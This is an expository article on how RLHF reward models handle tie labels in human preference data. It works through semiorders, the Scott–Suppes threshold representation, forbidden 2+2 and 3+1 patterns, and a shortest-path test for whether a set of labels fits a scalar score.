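# Can a scalar reward model represent human preference labels that include ties? Semiorders and just-noticeable differences

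## Comparison labels, ties and scalar reward models

People who compare two things often find neither one better, but this indifference, unlike equality, need not be transitive. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) gives the standard example. Suppose a coffee drinker prefers one cube of sugar to five and is given 401 cups. The first contains one cube's weight of sugar and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more, so the last contains five. Nobody can taste a hundredth of a cube, so the drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet prefers the first cup to the last. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between the first and the last.

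Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, treats the example as a version of the sorites paradox, in which a heap of sand never stops being a heap because no single grain makes the difference. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021), in *Unit representation of semiorders I*, point out that the economist Armstrong had published a similar case about bread and cheese in 1939. In 1956 Luce added a theory of such cases, based on the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest difference in value that a person can detect. A hundredth of a cube is below the drinker's JND, and four cubes are well above it.

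The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a chatbot gives three answers to a question about how mortgages work. Answer a is clear, answer b is the same except for one wordy paragraph, and answer c has two wordy paragraphs. A labeller (someone a developer pays to compare answers) says that neither a nor b is better, says the same of b and c, but picks a over c. The first two labels, written a ~ b and b ~ c, are tie labels, and the third, a ≻ c, is a strict label. A tie label records only that the labeller called neither answer better. The labeller may have seen no difference, seen one and not cared, or felt that the good and bad points cancelled out.

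AI developers have a practical stake in whether one number per response can account for labels like these, because the usual way of training a chatbot on human comparisons turns the comparisons into such numbers.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preference data and train a reward model on it, then optimise the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on the end. It reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r, which is why it is called a scalar reward model.

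No labeller ever supplies r. The training data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label saying which response won, and a statistical model has to connect the labels to the scores. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(x beats y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 2 gives the leader 88%. Training then adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over the dataset,

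loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. It never reaches zero, so under a strict label a larger lead always lowers the loss a little further, though this effect shrinks quickly as the lead grows.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, and both scores belong to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a question about mortgages therefore changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and stresses that the loss indicates which of two responses to a prompt should score higher, but not whether either is good. Labels never compare responses to different prompts, so whether a scalar can represent somebody's labels can be settled one prompt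 at a time. The coffee problem requires at least three responses to a prompt, because a single pair can always be given scores that fit its label.

The same book adds that the Bradley–Terry model should be read as a local approximation to a complicated process, not as a claim that human values are literally scalar. That is a fair defence of the method, but it leaves open which labels the approximation can accommodate. In particular, the model leaves no probability for a tie, because the probability that x wins and the probability that y wins already add up to one.

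### What training pipelines do with ties

Many developers avoid ties by not giving annotators that option. Lambert gives the example of an eight-point scale with no midpoint, from Anthropic's early RLHF work, but also shows a five-point scale with "Tie" in the middle. With either kind of scale, developers usually reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a recent open dataset from NVIDIA with judgements on more than 40,000 pairs of responses, each made by three to five annotators. An annotator could call either response slightly better, better or much better (scored from −3 to 3, with no 0), or declare that neither response was valid. The team threw out any pair with an "invalid" vote, kept the three scores closest to each other, dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2, and rounded their average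 to a whole number. Some pairs still come out at 0, which can happen only when all three annotators said "slightly better" but split two to one over which response it was. The published data include these pairs, but the team left them out of reward model training. A 0 in this dataset therefore means that people mildly disagreed, not that one person failed to notice a difference.

How often such near-ties occur seems to depend partly on who labels the data. Scores cluster around 0 in the multilingual part of the dataset but peak near −2 and 2 in the other parts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two labelling firms may have trained their annotators to hedge to different degrees, although easier prompts in the multilingual part could also explain the difference.

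Labellers still encounter ties when they have no option to record them. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset. A user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for, and the dataset records a win for the first. Across ten reward models trained on that dataset, the difference in reward between the two responses averaged 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22. With responses this similar, the labeller probably had to guess.

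Suppose the labeller of the mortgage answers has no tie button and flips a coin whenever two answers seem equal. The labeller still reliably chooses a over c, but the other two comparisons are random, and one time in four they come out as b ≻ a and c ≻ b. Together with a ≻ c, these form a cycle, which no assignment of numbers can represent. The labels look irrational even though the labeller has a consistent sense of quality and only misses small differences.

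Other developers discard pairs that are too close. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the developers of Meta's Llama 3, who kept pairs where the chosen response was better or significantly better and chose to "discard samples with similar responses". They did this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons and leaves the reward model implicit in it. Chen and colleagues' translation and summarisation experiments give a reason for this. When they added closely matched pairs to the training data, with the marginally better response marked as the winner, ordinary DPO performed worse at the task. The best systems had all trained on clear preferences only.

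This kind of filtering probably misses many ties. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to score five open datasets of chosen and rejected responses. In four of them, the model's scores matched the recorded order for only 70–80% of the pairs. They suggest that some of the recorded preferences may be arbitrary or rest on nearly identical responses. Some of the mismatches must also be the reward model's mistakes, so the mismatch rate does not measure the number of hidden ties.

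A third practice is to keep the tie and count it as half a win for each side. The loss needs very little change for this. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) writes it as a cross-entropy in which the label y can be any number from 0 to 1, for instance the share of raters who preferred the first response:

loss = −y log σ(r(x) − r(y′)) − (1 − y) log σ(r(y′) − r(x)),

where x and y′ are the two responses. With y = 0.5 the loss is smallest when the scores are exactly equal, so a half-win pulls the two responses together. Forced choice has the same effect on average, if labellers really do choose at random when they see no difference. Liu and colleagues make that assumption and show that each response then receives its own probability of a clear win plus half the probability of a tie.

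It is not clear whether the choice between dropping ties and halving them matters much in practice. *RENEW* (2026) compares the two for world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, halving ties rather than dropping them cut the baseline method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. There was no consistent pattern across three environments, and most differences were within the margin of error. But the labels came from a program that declared a tie only when two predictions had identical error. Such ties are transitive, so the experiment has little bearing on a labeller who misses small differences.

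Finally, a developer can give ties their own probability. The Rao–Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) models extend Bradley–Terry in this way. Chen and colleagues put both into DPO and found that they could add tied pairs without losing performance. Liu and colleagues proposed the Rao–Kupper version for reward models. More recently, *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for generated video with a "Bradley–Terry with ties" loss, on the grounds that plain Bradley–Terry often assigns large score gaps to tied pairs and confuses them with decisive wins.

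### Three ways to read a score

These practices differ partly because they rest on different ideas of what a tie implies about the scores. The simplest is the sign rule, under which the higher score wins and only equal scores tie. Labels are representable under a rule if some assignment of scores reproduces every one of them. The mortgage labels are not representable under the sign rule. The label a ~ b forces r(a) = r(b), and b ~ c forces r(b) = r(c), so r(a) = r(c). But a ≻ c requires r(a) > r(c). No three numbers satisfy all three conditions, so a better network or more data would not help. The sign rule can produce only a weak order, which is a ranking in which ties are transitive.

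Luce's threshold rule gives the labeller a JND, δ. If u is the labeller's own sense of value, distinct from the fitted score r, then x ≻ y when u(x) > u(y) + δ, and x ~ y when u(x) and u(y) differ by at most δ. The rule is also used in machine learning; *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) presents it as a way to account for the limit of what a person can discern. The size of δ is only a choice of units, because dividing u by δ gives the same labels with a threshold of 1, which Bouyssou and Pirlot use throughout.

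If the threshold is 1 and the mortgage answers a, b and c score 1.2, 0.6 and 0, the scores reproduce all three labels. Neighbouring answers differ by 0.6, which is too small a difference to notice, so they tie. Answers a and c differ by 1.2, so a wins. Each response still has a single score, and only the rule for turning scores into labels has changed. Under the sign rule, the same scores would give a ≻ b and b ≻ c, although the labeller marked both pairs as ties.

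The threshold rule can produce more relations than the sign rule, but not all of them. For example, it cannot produce the circle from the coin-flipping labeller, because each strict label requires the score to drop by more than 1, and three drops cannot lead back to the starting score. On a finite set of responses, the relations it can produce are exactly the semiorders, as Scott and Suppes proved in 1958.

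The rule also affects what we can infer from a tie. Suppose the labels are a ≻ b and b ~ c. *ResponseRank* (2025) observes that a reward model with smoothly varying scores will tend to learn from these labels that a scores higher than c. This is correct under both rules. Under the sign rule, the labeller must also prefer a to c. Under the threshold rule, u(a) is more than u(b) + 1 and u(c) is at most u(b) + 1, so a still scores higher, but the labeller may not notice the difference. For example, scores of 1.2 for a, 0 for b and 0.9 for c give the labels a ≻ b, b ~ c and a ~ c.

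The probabilistic reading treats each label as a random draw whose odds depend on the score gap, as the Bradley–Terry formula does. Whatever the scores are, every strict label has some chance of occurring, so a set of strict labels can fit the model poorly but cannot contradict it. This holds even for three labels that form a circle. Plain Bradley–Terry cannot generate ties, however, so it cannot represent the mortgage labels as they stand. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models can generate any pattern of wins and ties, so the useful question is how probable the labels are under those models.

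If a developer instead enters the two ties as half-wins, the Bradley–Terry loss has a definite minimum for the mortgage answers, at scores of about 1.51, 0.76 and 0. The fitted model predicts that a beats c with probability 82% and beats b with probability 68%, even though a and b were labeled as tied. This happens because the two ties pull the scores together while the one win pushes them apart, and the minimum is a compromise between them. These scores happen to reproduce all three labels with a threshold of 1, but the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't supply that threshold. If the developer discarded the ties, the only label left would be a ≻ c, which any rule can represent, and there would be no information for this prompt about where b belongs.

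## Semiorders and their representation by a utility and a threshold

The threshold rule can reproduce the labels on the three mortgage answers, but not three strict labels that form a cycle. For other sets of labels, the theory of semiorders gives conditions, checkable from the labels alone, that determine whether the rule can reproduce them. It also gives a method for computing scores when the labels meet those conditions. The theory assumes that one labeller compares every pair of responses to a prompt and applies the threshold rule without error.

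Luce based the theory on axioms for people whose only limitation is that they miss small differences. In *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, Scott and Suppes (1958) simplified the axioms so that they mention only strict preference. They proved that, on a finite set, a preference relation satisfies these axioms exactly when the threshold rule can produce it. Bouyssou and Pirlot list twelve later publications that also prove this theorem. The subject may be older than Armstrong's bread and cheese example, since Balof, Doignon and Fiorini, in *The Representation Polyhedron of a Semiorder*, trace its history to three papers by the mathematician Norbert Wiener from the 1910s.

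### The axioms and the two forbidden patterns

A relation ≻ is a semiorder if it satisfies three conditions for all responses a, b, c and d, which need not be different from one another:

- Irreflexivity: a ≻ a never holds.
- Two-pair axiom: if a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ≻ d or c ≻ b.
- Chain axiom: if a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then a ≻ d or d ≻ c.

Mathematicians usually call the two-pair axiom the Ferrers condition and the chain axiom semitransitivity. Ties do not appear in the list because a tie is the absence of a strict label in either direction.

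Under the two-pair axiom, if a labeller can see that a is better than b and that c is better than d, then a may tie with d or c may tie with b, but not both. Under the chain axiom, if three responses get noticeably worse at each step, any fourth response must lose to the best of them or beat the worst.

The axioms also make strict preference transitive, because different letters can stand for the same response. Suppose a ≻ b and b ≻ d. Setting c = b in the two-pair axiom gives a ≻ d or b ≻ b, and irreflexivity excludes b ≻ b, so a ≻ d. Strict labels therefore cannot form a cycle, since transitivity would then give a ≻ a.

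Once strict preference is transitive, each of the other two axioms can fail in only one way. If the two-pair axiom fails, there are four responses with a ≻ b and c ≻ d, but neither a ≻ d nor c ≻ b. All other pairs must be ties, because any further strict preference would imply a ≻ d or c ≻ b by transitivity. For instance, if a ≻ c, then a ≻ c ≻ d gives a ≻ d. This is the 2+2 pattern. By the same reasoning, the chain axiom fails only in the 3+1 pattern, where a ≻ b ≻ c, a ≻ c, and d ties with all three. So on any set of responses, a semiorder is an irreflexive, transitive relation that contains neither pattern.

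Both patterns are easy to imagine in practice. Suppose two of the mortgage answers are in prose and two are in bullet points, and one answer in each format contains an arithmetic mistake. A labeller who prefers the correct answer within each format, but calls every comparison across formats a tie, produces a 2+2 pattern. A labeller produces a 3+1 pattern by ranking three prose answers with no mistakes, one mistake and two mistakes in that order, and judging a fourth answer, written as a table, to be tied with each of them.

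The threshold rule can produce many more patterns of labels than the sign rule as the number of responses grows, but it still excludes most of the transitive ones. If we ignore which response is which, there are five transitive patterns of strict labels on three responses. The sign rule can produce all but the mortgage pattern, in which a ≻ c and b is tied to both. On four responses there are 16 transitive patterns, of which the sign rule can produce 8 and the threshold rule can produce all but the 2+2 and 3+1 patterns. On ten responses there are about 2.6 million, of which the sign rule can produce 512 and the threshold rule 16,796, or fewer than one in 150. A labeller's comparisons of ten responses must therefore meet a fairly demanding condition to all fit a scalar with a threshold.

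### Why the threshold rule excludes both patterns

It only takes addition to show that no scores can produce the 2+2 pattern. With a threshold of 1, the labels a ≻ b and c ≻ d require

u(a) > u(b) + 1 and u(c) > u(d) + 1.

Adding these gives u(a) + u(c) > u(b) + u(d) + 2. But the ties a ~ d and b ~ c require

u(a) ≤ u(d) + 1 and u(c) ≤ u(b) + 1,

and these add up to u(a) + u(c) ≤ u(b) + u(d) + 2, which contradicts the first sum. The ties a ~ c and b ~ d play no part in the argument.

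In the 3+1 pattern, a's utility must exceed c's by more than 2, because a ≻ b and b ≻ c. But a ties with d and d ties with c, so the utilities in each pair differ by at most 1, and a's utility can exceed c's by at most 2. This contradiction does not depend on the tie between b and d.

These sums prove that every relation produced by the threshold rule is a semiorder. Irreflexivity holds because no score exceeds itself by more than 1. The converse is harder to prove because the axioms contain no numbers, so the proof has to construct the scores from the labels.

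### The trace: a ranking hidden in the ties

To assign scores, we first need to order the responses, including those that tie. A labeller who cannot tell two responses apart may still treat them differently when comparing each with a third. Among the mortgage answers, a and b tie, but a beats c and b does not. If the threshold rule holds, u(a) is more than u(c) + 1 and u(b) is at most u(c) + 1, so a must score higher than b.

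Scott and Suppes turn this kind of inference into a definition. Response x ranks at least as high as y if x beats everything that y beats, and everything that beats x also beats y. In symbols,

x ≽ y when, for every z, y ≻ z implies x ≻ z, and z ≻ x implies z ≻ y.

Later authors call this ranking the trace of the relation. When a label is strict, the trace ranks the winner above the loser. Two responses share a rank only if they are perfect substitutes, meaning that comparisons with other responses never distinguish them. The proof gives such responses the same score, so it can treat them as one.

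In an arbitrary set of labels, comparisons with third responses could give conflicting evidence about how to rank x and y, and the axioms prevent this. If x beats something that y does not beat, and y beats something that x does not beat, their wins conflict and the labels violate the two-pair axiom. The labels also violate this axiom if x and y each lose to something that does not beat the other. A conflict can also arise when the wins support ranking x higher and the losses support ranking y higher. Suppose x beats w and y does not, but x also loses to z and y does not. Then z ≻ x ≻ w, while y neither loses to z nor beats w, so the labels violate the chain axiom. The trace leaves a pair unranked only in these three cases. Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet (2006), in *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds*, prove that the trace ranks every pair exactly when the relation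 satisfies both axioms.

A semiorder can be shown as a table whose rows and columns both list the responses from best to worst according to the trace. A cell contains 1 if the row response beats the column response and 0 otherwise. The 1s fill the upper right corner, and their edge forms a staircase. Each row has 0s followed by 1s, and no row has its first 1 further left than the row above. Balof and colleagues credit Sharp and Mirkin with the result that a relation is a semiorder if and only if some ordering of the items produces a table like this, with 0s on the diagonal.

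The 2+2 pattern has no such table because a's row has a 1 under b and a 0 under d, while c's row has the reverse. Whether b's or d's column comes first, one of the two rows has a 1 to the left of a 0. In the 3+1 pattern, the rows and columns need different orders. Response b beats c, while d beats nothing, so b's row should be above d's. But a beats b and doesn't beat d, so b's column should be to the right of d's.

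### Scores for five responses

Suppose the labeller of the mortgage answers also sees two weaker answers, d and e, and compares all ten pairs. The labeller gives five strict labels (a ≻ c, a ≻ d, a ≻ e, b ≻ e and c ≻ e) and five ties (a ~ b, b ~ c, b ~ d, c ~ d and d ~ e).

The trace ranks the answers in alphabetical order. Answer a comes first because only a beats c and d. Answers b and c both beat only e, but b comes before c because c loses to a and b does not. Answer c comes before d because c beats e and d does not, and d comes before e because d loses to fewer answers. The table has the required staircase, and its last column gives the scores that the recipe below assigns.

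| Row beats column? | a | b | c | d | e | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.367 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.375 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.333 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |

The recipe comes from Scott and Suppes's proof. Number the responses from the bottom of the trace, so that e is 0, d is 1, c is 2, b is 3 and a is 4, and write s(i) for the score of response i. Work upwards. For each response i, find the lowest-ranked response that it does not beat, and call its number j. If j is 0, the response ties with the very bottom one, and its score is i/(i + 1). Otherwise,

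s(i) = i/(i + 1) × s(j) + 1/(i + 1) × s(j − 1) + 1.

Answer e gets 0/1 = 0, and d, which ties with e, gets 1/2. Answer c beats e but not d, so j is 1 and c's score is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0 + 1 = 1.333. Answer b also beats e but not d, but its weights are 3/4 and 1/4, so its score is 1.375. Answer a beats c but not b, so j is 3 and a's score is 4/5 × 1.375 + 1/5 × 1.333 + 1 = 2.367. The scores reproduce all ten labels. The pairs closest to the threshold of 1 are a ~ b, where the scores differ by 0.992, and a ≻ c, where they differ by 1.033.

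The formula adds 1 to a weighted average of two neighbouring scores, so the result is more than 1 above the best response that i should beat and less than 1 above the worst response that it should tie with. Because of the staircase, these two comparisons ensure that i beats everything below j and ties with everything from j up to itself. The weights change with i to separate responses that have the same limits. For example, b and c both have to beat e and tie with d, so both scores must lie between 1 and 1.5. The score for b puts more weight on the upper limit, which places b above c, as the trace requires. If a response beats everything below it, j equals i and the score appears on both sides of the equation. Solving for it gives s(i) = s(i − 1) + i + 1, which is more than 1 above every lower score.

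These are not the only scores that work; 2.3, 1.4, 1.2, 0.5 and 0 would do equally well.

Much of the table is also redundant. Balof and colleagues show that the labels at the corners of the staircase determine all the rest. They call the corner wins noses and the corner ties hollows. In this example, the noses are a ≻ c and c ≻ e, and the hollows are a ~ b, b ~ d and d ~ e. Answer b must score above c, since b is within 1 of a and c is not. Answer c must score above d, since d is within 1 of e and c is not. The other five labels then follow. For example, a is more than 1 above c, so it is also more than 1 above d. A developer who knew that the labeller followed the threshold rule could predict half of the ten labels from the other half.

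Each axiom mentions at most four responses, so Scott and Suppes conclude that checking every set of four is enough to tell whether a relation is a semiorder. No check of a fixed size is enough when people compare differences, judging for example whether the gap between a and b is larger than the gap between c and d. Scott and Suppes prove that, for any number n, there are judgements of this kind that no scores can fit, even though every subset of n items has scores that fit.

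### When the threshold varies

So far the threshold has been the same at every level of utility, which may seem unrealistic. Someone who easily tells a response with one mistake from a response with two may well miss the difference between 20 mistakes and 21. Luce's theory allowed for this with a JND function, which gives the smallest change a person can notice at each level of utility.

Suppose a labeller judges answers by how many useful details they contain, and prefers one answer to another only if it contains over 20% more. The labeller prefers an answer with 13 details to one with 10, but calls a tie between answers with 43 and 40. The threshold therefore grows with the number of details. If we take logarithms to base 1.2, the rule "more than 1.2 times as many" becomes "more than 1 higher". The first pair now differs by 1.44 and the second by 0.40, so a constant threshold of 1 on the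 logarithmic scale produces the same labels.

Such a rescaling is possible for a much wider range of thresholds, although it is not always as simple as a logarithm. Let x beat y when u(x) > u(y) + δ(y), where δ(y) ≥ 0 may depend on y. Call u(y) + δ(y) the bar for y, since a response must exceed it to beat y. The 2+2 pattern is still impossible, whatever the thresholds are. Since a beats b and c does not, u(a) is above the bar for b and u(c) is not, so u(a) > u(c). But c beats d and a does not, so u(c) > u(a), which is a contradiction.

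The 3+1 pattern cannot occur if we also require that u + δ never decreases as u rises. In that pattern, b beats c but d does not, so u(d) is lower than u(b). But a beats b and not d, so the bar u + δ is higher for d than for b. The condition rules out this combination, so the labels form a semiorder, and the Scott–Suppes theorem then gives new scores with a constant threshold. The condition is mild because the threshold can grow at any rate as utility rises, and can even shrink, as long as it does not shrink faster than utility rises.

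The condition fails in the following example. Let a, b and c have utilities 3, 1.5 and 0, each with a threshold of 1, so that a ≻ b ≻ c. Let d be a confusingly written answer with a utility of 0.8 and a threshold of 2.5. An answer needs a utility above 3.3 to beat d, and d would need a utility above 1 to beat c, so d ties with all three. If thresholds can vary this freely, the resulting relations are interval orders, a larger class than the semiorders.

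In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) write that it would be more desirable intuitively if Luce's result, with its varying threshold, were the strongest one possible, but "unfortunately" a constant threshold can always be found. This might disappoint a psychologist, because a threshold that grows with quality would be an interesting fact about perception. Such growth can never be detected from labels of this kind, since a different choice of scores makes the threshold constant. Luce also examined risky options whose utility is linear in their probabilities. That utility is fixed except for its zero and unit, so in this case the threshold function has a definite shape.

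This result lets the developer of a reward model fix δ at 1 without assuming that the labeller is equally sensitive at every level of quality. However, a gap of 1 between two good responses may not represent the same difference in quality as a gap of 1 between two bad ones.

### Infinite sets of responses

The theorem of Scott and Suppes can fail on an infinite set, even one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Aleskerov and colleagues give a counterexample due to Fishburn. It has an endless series of responses in which number m beats number n if m is greater than n + 1, while neighbours tie. It also has one ideal response that beats all the others. These labels satisfy all three axioms. But response 3 must score more than δ above response 1, response 5 more than δ above response 3, and so on, so the scores grow without limit and no number is high enough for the ideal response.

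A varying threshold can represent these preferences. Response n gets a utility of −1/n and a bar at −1/(n + 1), and the ideal response gets a utility of 0. Then m beats n exactly when m is greater than n + 1, the ideal response beats everything, and the thresholds shrink towards zero as n grows. Aleskerov and colleagues show that every semiorder on a countable set, meaning one whose members can be numbered, has a representation of this kind in which u + δ never decreases as u rises. The equivalence between constant and varying thresholds is therefore guaranteed only on finite sets, and Luce's version is more general on infinite ones.

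Fishburn's example contains an infinite chain of strict preferences with one response above the whole chain and another below it. A constant positive threshold δ rules out such a chain, because infinitely many steps of more than δ do not fit between two finite scores. On a countable set, such chains are the only obstacle to representing a semiorder with a constant threshold. Bouyssou and Pirlot credit the first proof to Manders in 1981, who relied on a theorem from mathematical logic, and a more elementary one to Beja and Gilboa in 1992. Bouyssou and Pirlot's own proof divides the responses into groups connected by ties, scores each group separately and then stacks the groups. The problem can arise only in the stacking. In Fishburn's example, the endless series is one group and the ideal response is another, and no finite score is high enough for the ideal response.

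Uncountable sets, such as all the points on a line, need a further condition to ensure that real-valued scores can represent every distinction. For these sets, it also matters whether the threshold rule is strict. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021) explain in *Unit representation of semiorders II* that δ is the largest unnoticeable difference if x's score must exceed y's by more than δ for x to be preferred, and the smallest noticeable difference if a lead of exactly δ is enough. On finite and countable sets, labels that fit one version of the rule also fit the other, although the scores may have to change. On uncountable sets, some relations fit only one version.

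None of this should be a problem for training a reward model. A chatbot builds each response from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per response, there are roughly 10^5000 possible responses to a prompt. That is far more than anyone could label, but it is finite, so the Scott–Suppes theorem covers all of them. Scott and Suppes doubted that any scientific situation strictly requires infinite data.

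An idealised model in which quality varies continuously need not have this problem either. Suppose Luce's coffee drinker had a cup for every amount of sugar between one cube and five, and could detect only differences of more than half a cube. There would be uncountably many cups, but no chain of strict preferences could contain more than eight. On a finite set, long chains still affect the range of the scores. If each response in a chain of 51 is better than the next, the best must score more than 50 thresholds above the worst. A reward model with a limited output range can represent such a chain if the developer makes δ small enough.

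## Testing whether a set of labels fits a scalar with a threshold

Checking the semiorder axioms requires a label for every pair of responses to a prompt. For ten responses that means 45 comparisons, and a developer may have only some of them. A more general test works on any collection of labels, complete or not. It makes the same assumptions as before, that one labeller applies the threshold rule without error, and it treats each label as a condition on the scores:

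- A strict label x ≻ y requires u(x) − u(y) > 1.
- A tie label x ~ y requires −1 ≤ u(x) − u(y) ≤ 1.
- A pair without a label imposes no condition.

A pair that nobody compared is therefore different from a pair that the labeller called a tie.

### Going round a loop

Suppose we follow the labels from response to response and return to where we started, crossing strict labels only from winner to loser and ties in either direction. Each strict label lowers the score by more than 1, and each tie can raise it by at most 1. Since we finish at the score we started from, the rises must equal the drops. A loop with any strict labels in it must therefore contain more ties than strict labels.

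The resulting cycle test checks whether any loop has at least as many strict labels as ties. Scores exist unless one does.

The three mortgage answers pass. The only loop that includes their strict label is a ≻ c ~ b ~ a, which has one strict label and two ties. The coin-flipping labeller's circle fails because it has three strict labels and no ties. The loop a ≻ b ≻ c ~ a, where strict preference is not transitive, also fails because it has two strict labels and one tie.

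Isaak (2009) points out in *Interval order representation via shortest paths* that both forbidden patterns contain a loop with two strict preferences and two ties. The 2+2 pattern contains the loop a ≻ b ~ c ≻ d ~ a, and the 3+1 pattern contains a ≻ b ≻ c ~ d ~ a. These loops violate the threshold rule by the narrowest possible margin. In the 2+2 pattern, if a and c score 1 and b and d score 0, all four pairs on the loop differ by exactly 1. Two of those pairs have strict labels and two are ties, but the threshold rule requires equal differences to get the same kind of label.

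The test is much stricter under the sign rule, where a tie means equal scores. Crossing a tie can then never offset a drop in score, so a loop fails if it contains even one strict label.

### Finding the scores

The argument so far shows that no scores fit the labels if there is an offending loop. Scores always exist if there is no such loop, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can find them.

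The test uses a graph of the n responses, in which the length of an arrow from x to y is the most by which u(y) may exceed u(x). Each strict label becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser with length −(1 + γ), where γ = 1/n is a small margin. Each tie becomes two arrows, one in each direction, each with length 1. The method can handle "at most" but not "less than", so strict labels need the margin.

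A loop with S strict labels and T ties has total length T − S − Sγ. If T > S, the total is positive, because T − S is at least 1 and Sγ is less than 1. The bound on Sγ holds because a loop that visits no response twice has at most n steps, and some of them are ties. If S ≥ 1 and S ≥ T, the total is negative. The offending loops are therefore exactly the loops of negative length. Boyadzhiyska, Isaak and Trenk (2017), in *Interval Orders with Two Interval Lengths*, prove the same equivalence for a more general problem in which each item has its own threshold, fixed in advance.

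Let u(y) be the length of the shortest route that ends at y, wherever it starts, counting a route with no steps as 0. If no loop has negative length, this number exists, because going round a loop never shortens a route. Suppose an arrow of length w runs from x to y. The shortest route to x, followed by this arrow, is a route to y, so u(y) is at most u(x) + w. This is the condition the arrow represents, so the scores meet every condition. The argument works even if some pairs have no arrow between them.

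Mathematicians call scores of this kind potentials. Aleskerov and colleagues call the approach the potential technique and cite two 1985 works that used it for finite semiorders, one by Roy and one by Roubens and Vincke.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm is a simple way to compute the shortest routes. It starts with every score at 0. In each round, it goes through every arrow from x to y with weight w, and lowers u(y) to u(x) + w if u(y) is higher. A shortest route has at most n − 1 steps, so the scores settle after at most n − 1 rounds. If a score still falls in round n, there is a negative loop, which the algorithm can find by tracing back through the arrows that lowered the scores.

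For the five mortgage answers from the staircase table, n = 5, so a strict label has length −1.2. Answer a stays at 0. The label a ≻ c lowers c to −1.2, and c ≻ e lowers e to −2.4. Because d ties with e, d can be at most −1.4, and because b ties with d, b can be at most −0.4. Adding 2.4 to everything gives scores of 2.4, 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 0 for a to e. These scores reproduce all ten labels, although they differ from the ones that Scott and Suppes's recipe assigns. In two of the ties, b ~ d and d ~ e, the scores differ by exactly 1, which the rule still counts as a tie.

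This takes very little computing. Ten responses have 45 pairs and therefore at most 90 arrows, so ten rounds require at most 900 checks. If every pair of n responses has a label, the work grows with n³. *An algorithmic proof that semiorders are representable* (Avery, 1992) gives a faster method for complete semiorders, which constructs the scores in time proportional to n². *The Parametric Closure Problem* (2015) also cites this bound. No method could be much faster, because reading all the labels takes about that long.

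The test gives evidence that a person can check by hand, either a list of scores if the labels fit or a loop if they don't. In *A Simple Proof Characterizing Interval Orders* (2017), Boyadzhiyska, Isaak and Trenk show how to extract a 2+2 or a 3+1 pattern from the shortest negative loop when the labels are complete and strict preference is transitive. They also extend the method to a looser rule, in which each response has its own threshold between 1 and some whole number k. Such thresholds can reproduce the labels unless there is a 2+2 pattern or a chain of k + 2 responses that all tie with one further response. If thresholds may differ by a factor of two, for example, they can accommodate a 3+1 pattern but not a chain of four responses that all tie with a fifth. A developer whose labels fail the ordinary test can therefore find out whether unequal thresholds would help and, if so, how unequal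 they would have to be.

### Why four responses at a time are not enough

With complete labels, checking every set of four responses is enough. With missing pairs it isn't. Suppose a labeller sees six mortgage answers in three formats: prose, bullet points and a table. Each format has one correct answer and one with an arithmetic mistake. Let a and b be the correct and the flawed prose answers, c and d the two bulleted answers, and e and f the two tables. The labeller makes six comparisons:

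a ≻ b, b ~ c, c ≻ d, d ~ e, e ≻ f, f ~ a.

Within each format, the correct answer beats the flawed one. Each flawed answer ties with the correct answer in the next format. None of these labels looks odd, and the four-response check can't be applied because no set of three answers, let alone four, has a label for every pair.

The six labels form a loop of three strict labels and three ties, and no scores can fit them all. The strict label between a and b means that u(a) is more than u(b) + 1, and the tie between b and c means that u(b) + 1 is at least u(c), so a must score higher than c. By the same reasoning, c must score higher than e, and e higher than a, which is impossible. If we run Bellman–Ford on these labels, the loop has a length of −0.5, so the scores keep falling and never settle.

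Removing any one answer leaves a chain of labels with no way back to the start except across ties, so scores can fit the labels on any five answers. Longer loops that alternate strict labels and ties behave the same way. For any number m, there is an incomplete set of labels that no scores can fit, even though scores can fit the labels on any m of the answers. When pairs are missing, therefore, checking subsets of a fixed size is not enough to show that scores exist for the whole set.

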